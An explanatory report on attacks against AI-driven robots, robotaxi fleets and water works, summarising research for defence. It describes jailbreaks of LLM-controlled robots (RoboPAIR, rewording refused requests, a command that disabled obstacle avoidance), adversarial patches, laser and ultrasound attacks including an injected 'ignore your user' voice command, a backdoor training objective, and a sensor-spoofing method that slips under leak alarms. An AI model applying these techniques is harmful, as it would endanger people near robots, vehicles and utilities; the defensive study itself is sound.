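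Authentication also doesn't prevent false labels. A roof's genuine owner could wrongly label it safe, as the text on CHAI's roof did. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* says the researchers plan to study how to authenticate text and how to check that an instruction is consistent with the robot's task and safety. For a landing drone, that check would mean looking for people and debris on the roof, whatever is written on it.

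## Robots driven by language models

The vision-language models in cars and drones mostly advise other software, but in many newer robots a model decides what the machine does. These robots have two main designs. In one, a language model acts as a planner, breaking a request into steps and calling a ready-made skill for each, such as walking forward or taking a picture. Conventional software then turns each skill into motor commands. In the other, a vision-language-action model outputs the movement directly. For a robot arm, each output may be seven numbers: three for how far to move the hand, three for how far to turn it, and one to open or close the gripper.

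An attacker who wants to misuse a planner must get it to call the wrong skills, usually with words. A vision-language-action model can also go wrong because of a picture on the table or a laser pointed at the camera, and it may produce no written plan to inspect before the arm moves. Attackers can also tamper with either kind of model before the robot's owner receives it, or ignore the model and break into the robot's ordinary software.

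### Talking a planner into harm

Jailbreaking means wording a request so that a language model does something its developer trained it to refuse. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) presents RoboPAIR, a method that automates this for robots. An attacking language model writes a request, the robot's model answers, and a third model scores how fully the answer complies. The attacking model uses the score to improve its next request, for up to ten rounds. An earlier version for chatbots did poorly on robots because it often asked for information instead of movement, or led the robot's model to invent skills the robot didn't have. RoboPAIR therefore gives the attacking model a list of the robot's real skills and checks whether the robot could run the resulting plan.

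The researchers tried seven harmful tasks on each of three systems, five times each.

| System | What the attacker knew | What counted as success | Asked directly | With RoboPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins, a driving model from Nvidia | Everything, including the model's internal values | A dangerous driving plan for a video clip | 5 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Clearpath Jackal, a wheeled robot with GPT-4o as its planner | The planner's standing instructions and the system's design | Carrying out actions that served the harmful task | 1 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
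| Unitree Go2, a robot dog using GPT-3.5 | Nothing at first, with access only by voice | Physically carrying out the requested action | 3 of 35 | 35 of 35 |

No vehicle moved in the Dolphins test. The Go2 result is the most important of the three because the robot was a commercial product and performed the actions. The researchers first got the Go2 to reveal its standing instructions. They then ran the search on a computer, using OpenAI's models with those instructions, and read the successful requests aloud through the robot's phone app. An attacker would need the same access to the app, or another way to speak to the robot as its user.

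The physical action could also be very small. "Delivering a bomb" meant walking forward one metre and sitting down, which is harmless unless the robot dog is carrying a bomb.

The success of much simpler methods matters more than RoboPAIR's perfect score. When the Go2 refused a request, asking again with fewer details about the situation worked 34 times out of 35. Robey and colleagues question whether attacking robots like these requires an automated search.

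The language models in these tests are now several generations old, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a robot with a current model would behave. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*, a survey from January 2026, adds that methods like RoboPAIR need a lot of computing power and considerable access to the target. These requirements limit automated searches more than they limit a user who rewords a request. The survey also describes a failure that chatbots do not have in the same form, in which a model may refuse a command in words but still output the plan that carries it out. If the robot's software runs any valid plan it receives, the refusal has no effect.

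### Why a refusal can miss a harmful movement

Developers train chatbots to refuse requests for harmful text, such as instructions for making a bomb. Such text is dangerous anywhere, but Robey and colleagues point out that the danger of a robot's movement depends on its surroundings.

In the notation of the control loop, the harm H(x, u) depends on the physical state x and the movement u, but a refusal rule based only on wording is a function r(c) of the instruction c. The instruction "walk forward one metre" is the same c in an empty corridor and in front of a child, so r gives the same decision in both places and is wrong in one of them. Training on more examples of harmful wording can't fix this, because the wording here is harmless.

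A planner that receives camera images has some information about its surroundings. It still has to predict how its next step would affect, for example, a child in the picture, which is a different skill from recognising a malicious sentence. A vision-language-action model that outputs only movements cannot refuse in words, so it would have to learn from examples when to stay still.

The Go2 had a more basic weakness in that its language model could use a command that switched off obstacle avoidance. Robey and colleagues used this command to make the robot dog walk into whatever was in front of it. Unitree could prevent this by removing the model's access to the command, without making the model any better at judging requests.

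### Printed patches and robot arms

A printed patch in view of a robot's camera can make a vision-language-action model move the robot incorrectly, much as similar patterns can fool a car's sign recognition. *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2024) reported an attack success rate of more than 43% on a real robot with one of the early patches.

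Later patches were more disruptive. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) tested two tasks on a real robot, with 50 trials of each task under each condition. The robot put a bottle into a pot in 72% of trials without the patch and 12% with it. It moved a toy tiger from one bowl to another in 58% of trials without the patch and 8% with it. The attacker needed some information from inside the model and a recording of the start of the task.

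Lu, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, a study published at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, tested how well patches transfer between models in LIBERO, a simulator in which robot arms do household tasks. Their patch covered about 5% of the camera image and did not hide the objects the robot had to handle. They designed it on OpenVLA, a model that anyone can download, and used it against two others:

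- OpenVLA-OFT is a descendant of OpenVLA with improved training. The version that had learned all four of LIBERO's task sets completed 98% of tasks without the patch and 6% with it.
- π0 has a different design and different training data. It completed 92% of tasks without the patch and 86% with it.

The patch therefore transferred very well to a close relative and poorly to an unrelated model. The researchers' own analysis helps explain why. They assume that a roughly linear mapping connects the visual features of the two models, which are the lists of numbers that each model computes from an image. Under that assumption,

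‖Δg‖ ≥ σ‖Δz‖ − ε

Here Δz is the change that the patch causes in the features of the attacker's model, and Δg is the change it causes in the target's features. The mapping can shrink a change to no less than a fraction σ of its original size, and ε is the part that the mapping fails to capture. If the models are alike, a patch that strongly disturbs the attacker's model must also disturb the target. If they differ a lot, ε can be larger than σ‖Δz‖, and the formula then doesn't guarantee any change in the target's features.

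Lu, Yi and colleagues also designed a patch using a version of OpenVLA trained on recordings of real robots. This patch cut the success rate of the same OpenVLA-OFT model only to 40%. They call this the "physical" setting, but its success rates also come from the simulator.

People might notice a patch that looks like coloured noise, so *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses an image generator to make patches that look like ordinary pictures. The attacker needs only to send the model images and instructions and see which movements it predicts. In the simulator, these patches had an average success rate of 86% against OpenVLA. By the same measure, the "attack" succeeded 23.5% of the time with no patch, because the robot often fails anyway, and 39.5% of the time with an ordinary picture in view. The optimised pattern therefore added about 46 percentage points over an ordinary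 picture. In a physical test, a Franka arm, a common research robot, stalled while a printed patch was in view.

Most of these figures count failed tasks, which are not necessarily dangerous. An arm that freezes, for example, is usually in its safest state. The risk to people is greater if an attacker can choose the arm's movement, as Han and colleagues set out to do, or make the gripper drop what it is holding.

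### Lasers, ultrasound and false voices

In *Phantom Menace*, presented at the AI conference AAAI in 2026, Lu, Chen and colleagues used physical signals to attack a robot's camera and microphone. Their attacker doesn't need to know anything about the model but has to bring equipment close to the robot. A laser can blind the camera or add coloured stripes to the picture, and electromagnetic interference can corrupt the image on its way from the camera to the computer. Ultrasound can make the camera's image stabiliser correct for motion that isn't there, which blurs the picture. Ultrasound can also drown out a spoken instruction or add a false one that people nearby can't hear.

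The researchers simulated eight attacks on four models and then carried them out on a real Franka arm, with ten trials for each combination. The table gives the share of tasks that two of the models completed. The simulator figures are averages over four sets of tasks, with the camera attacks at their strongest setting.

| Attack | OpenVLA-OFT, simulator | OpenVLA-OFT, real arm | π0, simulator | π0, real arm |
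|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 8 of 10 | 94% | 10 of 10 |
| Laser blinding | 48% | 0 of 10 | 53% | 0 of 10 |
| Projected image | 93% | 1 of 10 | 91% | 1 of 10 |
| Laser stripes | 83% | 0 of 10 | 76% | 3 of 10 |
| Electromagnetic stripes | 96% | 0 of 10 | 93% | 6 of 10 |
| Electromagnetic cut in the image | 66% | 0 of 10 | 76% | 0 of 10 |
| Ultrasound blur | 45% | 0 of 10 | 61% | 1 of 10 |
| Instruction drowned out | 62% | 7 of 10 | 18% | 0 of 10 |
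| False instruction added | 2% | 0 of 10 | 78% | 9 of 10 |

The two microphone attacks did about as much damage on the real arm as in simulation, but the camera attacks did far more, although Lu, Chen and colleagues say that the real tests agreed closely with the simulation. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, even with only ten trials, because a model that really completed 91% of tasks would almost never complete only one in ten. The difference may come partly from training, since the researchers prepared the models for the real arm with just one hour of recordings of a single block-moving task. The real signals may also have been stronger than the simulated ones. In either case, a good score in the simulator was poor evidence that a real robot would withstand the attack. Road-sign attacks mostly showed the opposite pattern, working on research models but failing on real cars.

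The false instruction told the robot to ignore its user and stay still. OpenVLA-OFT obeyed, while π0 nearly always carried on with its task. The researchers attribute the difference to OpenVLA-OFT's extra machinery for following language closely, and suggest that π0 may have memorised which actions go with which scene. A robot that follows its owner's instructions more closely can also be easier for a stranger to command if it can't tell who is giving the instructions.

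On the real arm, attacks caused dropped objects, wrong grasps, erratic movements and collisions with nearby objects. As a defence, the researchers retrained the models with attacked images mixed into the training data. This lowered OpenVLA's success rate on undisturbed tasks by about three percentage points. Under medium ultrasound blur, the retrained model completed 44% of tasks on average, up from almost none. It still completed only 16% when interference cut the image. The reported tests of this defence were in the simulator and used the same six camera attacks that the models had trained on, so they don't show how well the models would perform under a new attack.

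### Backdoors in shared models

Few companies train a robot model from nothing. They usually download one and fine-tune it, which means training it further on recordings from their own robots. An attacker who publishes a model, or contributes to its training data, can plant a backdoor before any customer sees it. A common way is to train the model to make this sum small:

E[ L( π(y, c), u ) ] + λ × E[ L( π(y′, c), u* ) ]

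The first average covers ordinary examples, in which the model π should respond to the sensor reading y and the instruction c with the correct movement u. The second covers examples y′ that contain a trigger, such as a particular mug on the table, and trains the model to make the movement u* that the attacker wants. L measures the error, and λ sets the weight given to the hidden behaviour. The finished model does well in tests without the trigger.

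When a customer fine-tunes the model, the training reduces only its error on the customer's own recordings. If the mug never appears in those recordings, the training does not penalise the hidden movement. Fine-tuning may still weaken the backdoor by accident, because it changes values that the backdoor relies on, but an attacker can plan for that. *VLA-Hijack* (2026) cites a study from the same year, *Inject Once Survive Later*, on backdoors designed to survive fine-tuning.

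In their survey *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain that later training can strengthen a backdoor if the robot has stored the triggered movement as normal experience. They also warn that one poisoned model for generating artificial training videos could contaminate many robot models whose developers never handled the original poisoned data.

A digital signature on the model file doesn't help if the backdoor was there when the publisher signed it. Testing with many unusual objects could reveal a backdoor by luck, but the attacker can choose from far more triggers than a tester can try.

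### The Bluetooth flaw in Unitree's robots

In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published details of a flaw they named UniPwn in several Unitree robots. It affected the Go2 robot dog, which Robey and colleagues had jailbroken, as well as the B2 robot dog and the G1 and H1 humanoids. Owners use Bluetooth to connect these robots to Wi-Fi. Unitree had protected this connection with the same secret keys in every robot, so anyone who extracted the keys from one robot could pass as the owner of another. Because the set-up software also failed to check properly what it received, an attacker within Bluetooth range could take full control of the robot's computer.

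A hijacked robot could then look for other Unitree robots nearby and take them over in the same way, without further human help. The researchers were describing what the flaw made possible, and their disclosure is not evidence of an outbreak. Bluetooth's short range would slow the spread between distant sites, but robots in the same warehouse or laboratory would be within range of each other, and a walking robot can carry the infection to a new site.

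The researchers said they had contacted Unitree in May 2025 and went public after the company stopped answering in July. At the end of September, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them to customers soon.

UniPwn is a conventional software fault that would exist even if the robots had no language model. Training a model to refuse harmful requests would not prevent the attack, because the attacker doesn't need to ask the model for anything. The standard remedies are to give each robot a different key and to have the software check its input. The fault differs from a similar one in a home router because the hijacked computer is in a robot that can walk.

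### The language model, the machine or the join

Researchers disagree about where the main weakness of such robots lies. Ma and colleagues compare three possible sources: the language model, the machine around it, and the way the two fit together. They argue that a significant class of failures comes from the third, mainly because a plan can be correct in language but unsafe in practice, since words leave out force, friction and timing. For example, a clear and well-meant request to "move quickly" can lead a robot arm to use too much force near a person.

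Asking which repair would have stopped each attack is one way to test Ma and colleagues' claim. UniPwn would have been stopped by repairing the machine's ordinary software, and the language model is irrelevant to it. Stopping the printed patches would mainly have required a more robust model. The join best explains the Go2's collisions. The language model accepted a harmful request, but it could cause a collision only because Unitree had let it switch off obstacle avoidance. The claim therefore fits planners well but covers only part of the rest. In a vision-language-action model, the join between seeing and moving lies inside one neural network, where engineers can't easily put a check. Liu, Guo and colleagues call for new ways to observe what happens inside such models.

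The surveys do not provide counts that could settle the question. Ma and colleagues classify weaknesses but do not count real incidents. Li and colleagues object that Ma and colleagues do not break attacks and defences down by component. Their own survey, which draws on more than 500 papers, sorts attacks and defences into five layers, from perception to robots with memory and tools, and they argue that a weakness in an inner layer spreads outwards. Liu, Guo and colleagues treat an attack as a route, and on that view the three answers often describe different points along it. For example, a patch seen by the camera misleads the model and causes a collision that a speed limit might have made harmless.

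This also helps explain why the 61 records of defences collected by Liu, Guo and colleagues are concentrated at the end of the route, where software checks or corrects a movement just before or during its execution. A check there can catch a dangerous movement whether a jailbreak, a patch or a backdoor caused it, but it can't restore the task, so an attacker can still stop the robot from working.

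If the check runs on the computer that UniPwn takes over, the attacker can turn it off. Some developers use a world model for this check, a neural network that predicts the result of a given movement by the robot. Liu, Chen and colleagues warn that such a model can be wrong or compromised itself, and may then approve a dangerous movement with high confidence. A fixed limit on speed and force in separate hardware avoids both problems, though it will sometimes stop a safe movement.

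## Robotaxi fleets that stopped all at once: San Francisco and Wuhan

Robots should usually stop when they are unsure what to do. Robotaxis follow much the same rule, and twice it has left many of them stopped in traffic at once. A power cut caused the stoppage in San Francisco in December 2025, and police blamed a "system failure" for the one in Wuhan in March 2026. Neither has been reported as an attack. But both show that the cars in a fleet share dependencies, and an attacker could stop many cars by disrupting one of those dependencies, without breaking into any of the cars.

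### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

When a Waymo car's software is uncertain, it can send a question to staff who provide remote assistance, which Waymo calls "fleet response". Gizmodo notes that the company carefully distinguishes this from remote driving, because the staff give feedback while the car's software stays in control.

On 20 December, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Smart Cities Dive (2025) reports that the outage began at 1:09 pm and affected about 130,000 customers at its peak. Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns, but sometimes a car first sends remote staff a request to confirm that it may go and waits for the answer.

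Waymo gave its account three days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). It said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but the outage caused "a concentrated spike" in confirmation requests, and the backlog delayed some answers. Waymo had introduced the confirmation check as a precaution during early deployment, and said it was now adapting the check to a larger fleet.

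Waymo (2026) reported in a January filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid robotaxi rides, that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. Requests rose well above their usual level at about 5 pm, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the state's definition of needing outside help, and in over 96% of these the car then drove on by itself. This figure counts stops, an average of nearly two per car, though KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (2026) both reported it as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion.

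### What the city's records add

Much of what the public knows about the effect on emergency services comes from SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed on behalf of the city's police, fire and emergency departments as well. It describes three cases in which a Waymo car got in the way of the fire department:

- At 2:20 pm, the first crew to reach the burning substation found a Waymo blocking traffic and had to move it so that other units could get in.
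- An ambulance sent out at 5:14 pm met a disabled Waymo on the way and arrived 40 minutes late.
- After 5:32 pm, a Waymo blocked Grant Avenue and held up a fire crew on its way to another fire. A dispatcher who called the company about it was on hold at 5:45 pm and still on hold at 5:53 pm.

The substation case doesn't fit Waymo's explanation well. The car stopped more than two hours before the surge in requests, at a time when Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals. Something other than an overloaded queue may have stopped it.

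Waymo's telephone hotline for emergency services also failed that evening. City dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The mayor, Daniel Lurie, ended up texting Waymo's co-chief executive about the blocked fire engine, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). At a city hearing in March, Waymo said the surge in assistance requests, which had left the cars stuck, had also delayed answers on the hotline.

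The city identified 42 separate incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service, because stopping new trips does not clear the cars already on the road. One public transport vehicle was delayed 41 minutes behind a Waymo. SFMTA thinks these numbers are too low, since staff had more urgent work than keeping records, but acknowledges that it can't fully separate the cars' effects from the blackout's.

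Accounts of how many cars people had to move differ slightly. Waymo told KQED that its own roadside crews or tow trucks made 62 retrievals and first responders made two, while city records show first responders moving cars in at least four incidents. Nobody outside the company and its regulator knows how long most of the stops lasted. Waymo declined to tell the hearing how long its cars had obstructed traffic, and *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* (Hatlestad, 2026), an opinion piece critical of robotaxis, says the company redacts such durations from its regular reports to the state. Futurism's *Beta Tested*, which relays a Fast Company review of public records, says city transport staff's calls to Waymo to resolve such problems lasted about 20 minutes on average.

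San Francisco had seen long stops before. The City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) lists unexpected stops of minutes to hours by cars from Cruise, a rival company that has since closed. The 2025 incident was new because so many cars stopped in one evening.

### How a backlog grows

Suppose N cars each meet a dark signal every T minutes, and a share p of those meetings leads to a question. If c operators each take m minutes per question, a backlog grows whenever

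N × p / T > c / m

If 800 cars each encounter a dark traffic signal every three minutes, the fleet has about 267 encounters a minute. If 5% of these lead to a question for an operator, about 13 questions arrive each minute, which 20 operators can handle if each answers one a minute. At 15%, 40 questions arrive each minute and the operators can answer only 20. After ten minutes the backlog is 200, and a car joining the queue then would wait another ten minutes.

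That sum slightly overstates the growth, because cars already in the queue don't reach new signals. Allowing for this, the backlog reaches about 160 cars after ten minutes and eventually levels off at 400. Half the fleet is then stopped, with each stopped car waiting about 20 minutes.

The tipping point is 7.5%, not far above the share that the operators handle comfortably. The fleet can cross it without any component failing if the cars all become somewhat less certain at the same time.

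These numbers are illustrative. At this rate, the imaginary fleet would meet 7,000 dark signals in 26 minutes, whereas Waymo's cars took all day to cross that many. Waymo has not published how many requests its cars sent or how many people were answering them that evening. KQED reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, though the San Francisco County Transportation Authority says the company would not disclose the ratio of operators to cars.

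Delays in a real queue can also be longer than the formula predicts. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith suggests that sorting and assigning requests badly could cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. He also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. In such a jam, answering one car's request doesn't free it, and staff may have to release the cars in a particular order.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

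On the evening of 31 March, Wuhan police received reports that cars from Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, had stopped in the middle of roads and could not move. A traffic officer said at least 100 cars were affected, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic and called the police.

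*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes a passenger whose car stopped abruptly on an elevated ring road. His calls to customer service went unanswered. About half an hour later, the car played a recorded message citing a "network issue". His 20-minute journey took nearly two hours. No one reported injuries, but online videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stopped cars.

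The term "system failure" does not identify a cause, and on 1 April the police said they were still investigating. Neither Reuters nor Wang established a cause, and Baidu had made no public statement when they published their reports. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a breakdown in communication between the cars and the company's central system was more likely than a fault in the driving software. That would fit the recorded message and so many cars stopping together. But Zhu was inferring this from outside the company, and a faulty update or a crashed server could have looked the same to people on the street.

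After the outage, Chinese regulators suspended new licences for automated vehicles and paused approvals for pilot schemes nationwide, according to S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*.

If Zhu is right, the two fleets failed at different points. In San Francisco the cars could still reach the company, but it had too few people available to answer them. In Wuhan the cars may have lost their connection to the company, in which case extra staff would not have helped.

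### When stopping is safe

Automated vehicles generally stop and ask for help when they are uncertain, Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025). This makes sense for a single car, because a moving car that misjudges the road can kill someone within seconds, while a stationary one gives other people time to react and its operator time to think. Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a car should reach when it can't continue its trip.

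The safety of a stop depends on where the car stands and for how long. Stopping at the kerb is nearly always safe, but stopping in a lane on an elevated ring road is not, because drivers behind don't expect a stationary car there and the passengers can't get out. Smith, a legal scholar who has worked on the definitions of automated driving, wants a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition. He thinks a car that pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not belongs in a lower class of automation that still relies on a human to take over.

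The harm a stopped car does also depends on how many others have stopped. Suppose each of 800 cars is stuck 1% of the time, independently of the others. On average eight are stuck at any moment, and the chance of 100 at once is practically zero. A company could run such a fleet for years and conclude that its stops were harmless. But if all 800 depend on the same server and it fails, they can all stop together, however reliable each car is. This is called a correlated failure, and the records of individual cars are almost no help in predicting it.

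Other traffic can get round one stationary car, but when many cars stop at once, several can block a junction, and the tow trucks sent to remove them have to use the same streets as ambulances.

### The dependencies an attacker could aim at

| Shared dependency | What happened to it | What an attacker would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signals | Went dark across much of San Francisco | Disrupt the power supply or many signals at once |
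| Remote staff | Received questions faster than they could answer | Make many cars unsure together, or put the control centre out of action |
| Link to the company | Probably failed in Wuhan, in Zhu's view | Block communications in an area, or disable the central servers |
| Emergency hotline | Kept San Francisco's dispatchers on hold | Tie up the line |
| Depots | Lost power in San Francisco, according to Waymo | Cut the supply or block the way in |

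The routes differ greatly in difficulty. Someone who can black out a third of a city has already done far more harm than the stopped robotaxis would add. Confusing hundreds of cars with objects or signs would take people at many junctions, and a small attempt would not stop the whole fleet. The company's servers are the most attractive target because they are few and an attacker can try to reach them from anywhere, as the break-ins through carmakers' servers showed. The outages don't show how hard it would be to break into them.

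An attacker could also choose when to stop a fleet. The San Francisco stoppage did the most harm where it coincided, by chance, with a fire or a medical call.

### Letting the car decide

Waymo's main fix was to make its cars request confirmation less often. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, so that cars there make fewer requests before crossing dark traffic signals, and it has set up an internal alert for sudden rises in requests. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued in Mass Transit that the jams would have cleared if the cars had been free to act without the extra check.

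This lowers p in the formula, but the check also protected against deception. If someone covers a working signal, a car may take it for a dark one and treat the junction as a four-way stop while the cross traffic has a green light. A remote operator might notice that the other signals were lit. The blackout marker is also a central setting, so an intruder who could switch it on would make many cars less cautious at once without having to tamper with each one. Waymo could limit the damage by applying the marker only to signals that a car's own cameras detect as dark, giving it an expiry time, and keeping the rule that the car must stop and give way.

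A fix for one kind of uncertainty may not help the cars handle another. The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* describes how congestion trapped cars near San Francisco's Presidio on 4 July 2026, where some ran out of power and had to be towed. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, reports that the mayor took the matter to the state. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Waymo's driverless cars blocked flooded junctions in the city and the company paused its service there again, the same month that California barred the cars from its freeways.

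To guard against the kind of failure suspected in Wuhan, cars need to be able to stop safely without a connection. Zhu said that the affected cars should ideally have pulled over to the roadside. If cars can do this on their own, an attacker gains much less from jamming their connections. The attacker could still take robotaxis out of service, but would find it harder to block streets with them.

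### More staff or fewer cars

Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters analysis. In the example, 40 operators instead of 20 could just about keep up with 40 questions a minute. But adding operators also adds accounts that an attacker could steal, and a second control centre gives attackers another place to break into.

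An attacker can do much less with a stolen account if remote staff can only make suggestions that the car checks against its own sensors, but the same restriction limits how much genuine staff can help. The fire department's deputy chief of operations told the March hearing that remote operators sometimes can't move a stalled car, so his crews have to do it.

Halving the fleet to 400 cars would have the same effect on the queue as doubling the staff. Cummings and Koopman both told Reuters that once a company's fleet passes a certain size, it should need additional permits that require it to show it can handle a large-scale failure. San Francisco made a milder request to the state, asking for emergency plans with requirements that increase with the size of the fleet and its service area.

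Unlike most of these remedies, a limit on fleet size gives an attacker no new way in. It can still weaken security somewhat if it spreads the same number of cars over more companies, because each company then has its own servers and control room to defend, and the smaller ones may defend them badly. Several companies could also rely on the same mobile network or cloud provider, and an outage there would still stop all their cars.

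California has not taken this approach so far. San Diego's transit agency objected to Waymo's expansion because stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, and cited the December outage. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records that the commission's staff asked Waymo for its procedures during major disruptions, ruled the transit agency's objection outside the scope of the review, and approved the expansion in August 2026. Fleets are also growing quickly in Texas. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) reports that Waymo added 771 vehicles in the state in six months, while the number Tesla had registered there rose from 42 in May to more than 1,500 in November.

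### Access for emergency crews

When a robotaxi blocks a San Francisco fire crew, someone has to leave the emergency to deal with it. Firefighters first try hand signals. If the car doesn't respond, they speak to the company through a microphone on the outside. If the company can't move the car remotely, it may release the controls so a firefighter can drive it away.

A California law passed in 2024, AB 1777, gave companies until 1 July 2026 to provide a line on which first responders reach a human within 30 seconds. Faster access also helps impostors, because staff under pressure to act quickly have little time to check who is calling. A caller who passes for a dispatcher might persuade them to move a car or release its controls. Dedicated lines from the city's dispatch centre, or codes agreed in advance, would let staff verify callers without delay.

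The city also sends companies "avoid the area" messages about emergencies. It sent two about the fire near Grant Avenue, at 5:32 and 5:37 pm, but a Waymo still blocked the street. San Francisco's emergency and fire departments want these messages to go directly into Waymo's software, but at the hearing the company would not commit to this. Direct integration would remove the delay, but also the person who might notice a false message. An attacker able to forge these messages could clear every robotaxi out of a district or crowd them into the streets around it. Digitally signing the messages and limiting the area and duration of each closure would reduce that risk, and unusually large closures could still require a person's approval.

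San Francisco also wants records of the number, duration and location of stops to plan for the next emergency. An attacker could use those records to see which junctions clog most easily. The city could receive exact locations in confidence while the public sees only totals and durations. SFMTA argues, however, that the basic facts about stops on public roads should be public.

Texas now requires companies to draw up emergency plans with local police. San Francisco wants to test such plans in joint exercises. Smith and the law professor Matthew Wansley have called for plans that cover lost communications and overwhelmed remote staff. An exercise that cuts off both the mobile network and the hotline would show whether a fleet can clear the road without them.

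## AI inside a water works: attack routes and official guidance

A fault at a water works can develop for a quarter of an hour while every screen shows normal values. These plants have run automatically for decades. Pumps start and stop at set tank levels, and dosing equipment adds chlorine in proportion to the flow. AI mostly has an advisory role, such as forecasting demand or flagging odd readings. It usually relies on the same sensors as the rest of the plant, so an attacker who falsifies the readings misleads the AI too.

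### The levels of a small water works

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and devices that monitor and run physical processes, as opposed to office information technology. Engineers often classify it with the Purdue model, a scheme from the early 1990s that ranks equipment by its distance from the physical process. In 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies from the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which applies the model to AI. The table adapts the guidance's levels and AI uses, some of which are only potential, to a small water works.

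| Level | Equipment | Use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Level sensors, flow meters, pumps, valves | Supplies the readings from which models learn |
| 1 | Programmable logic controllers (PLCs), rugged computers that read sensors and switch pumps | Small ready-trained models that spot odd readings or help hold a safe state |
| 2 | SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the software and screens through which operators watch and command the plant | Early warning of failing equipment |
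| 3 | Plant records, in a database called a historian | Maintenance forecasts and advice to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Office network, with work orders, email and billing | Language-model assistants and agents, often using data copied out of the plant |

A forecast of tomorrow's demand, which helps operators decide when to fill the tanks, would normally run at level 3 and appear as a number on a screen. But an AI that directly adjusts a set point, the value a controller tries to hold (such as a certain amount of chlorine per litre), needs a path back down to level 1 or 2, and an attacker who takes over that AI gets the same path.

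There is little public evidence of how many water works use AI in these ways. CISA gives examples but names no utility. K-water, South Korea's state water company, has gone further than most by using AI to set chemical doses at its Hwaseong treatment plant. In Industrial News' *CISA sets AI red lines for OT*, Rob Demain, chief executive of the British security company e2e-assure, says adoption across industry is limited. He says companies are adding tools for predictive maintenance, anomaly detection and optimisation, and some are piloting language-model assistants for engineers and operators.

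Ordinary automation is far more common than AI. New Hampshire Bulletin's *Cyber threats an immense and global challenge for NH’s water suppliers* (2026) reports that remote and automated operation lets the treatment plant in Concord, New Hampshire, run with less than half the staff it would need offline. Technicians can turn a valve or change a chemical dose remotely. This doesn't require AI, but running the plant this way leaves fewer people on site to notice when a screen shows wrong information.

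### A tank that overflows behind a normal reading

Take a tank with a floor area of 10 m² and walls 3.0 m high, holding 2.0 m of water. A pump brings in 0.03 m³ a second and the town draws 0.02 m³ a second. With A for the floor area, the level after t seconds is

h(t) = h(0) + (inflow − outflow) × t / A

The tank gains 0.01 m³ a second, so the level rises 1 mm a second and reaches the rim after 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. Normally the PLC stops the pump before that, when the sensor reads 2.7 m.

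Suppose an attacker freezes the tank-level reading at 2.0 m. The PLC keeps the pump running, and the operator sees a steady level. An AI that monitors only the level detects nothing unusual, and one that plans pumping might recommend filling the tank faster before the morning peak. Requiring the operator to approve that recommendation doesn't help, because the operator sees the same false reading.

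A simple program without machine learning can detect the false reading by comparing it with the level calculated from the flow meters. The gap between them grows by 1 mm a second, so an alarm set at 30 mm goes off after 30 seconds.

The meters are never exact, and an error of 1% in each could shift the calculated level by 3 mm a minute, or more than 4 m over a day. The program should therefore compare only a recent stretch, such as the last minute. An attacker who knows this can make the false reading rise at 0.6 mm a second instead of freezing it. The gap then grows by only 24 mm a minute, which is too little to trigger the alarm. The screen shows 2.6 m when the tank overflows. A second comparison over the last ten minutes closes most of this loophole. Meter errors could cause a gap of 30 mm in that time, so an alarm set at 100 mm would seldom sound by mistake. It would detect the slower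 deception after about four minutes.

All of this assumes that the flow meter readings are accurate. If the attacker also raises the reported outflow to 0.03 m³ a second, the figures balance and the frozen level reading looks correct. Falsifying two readings consistently is harder than falsifying one, but an attacker who controls the PLC that reports both may manage it.

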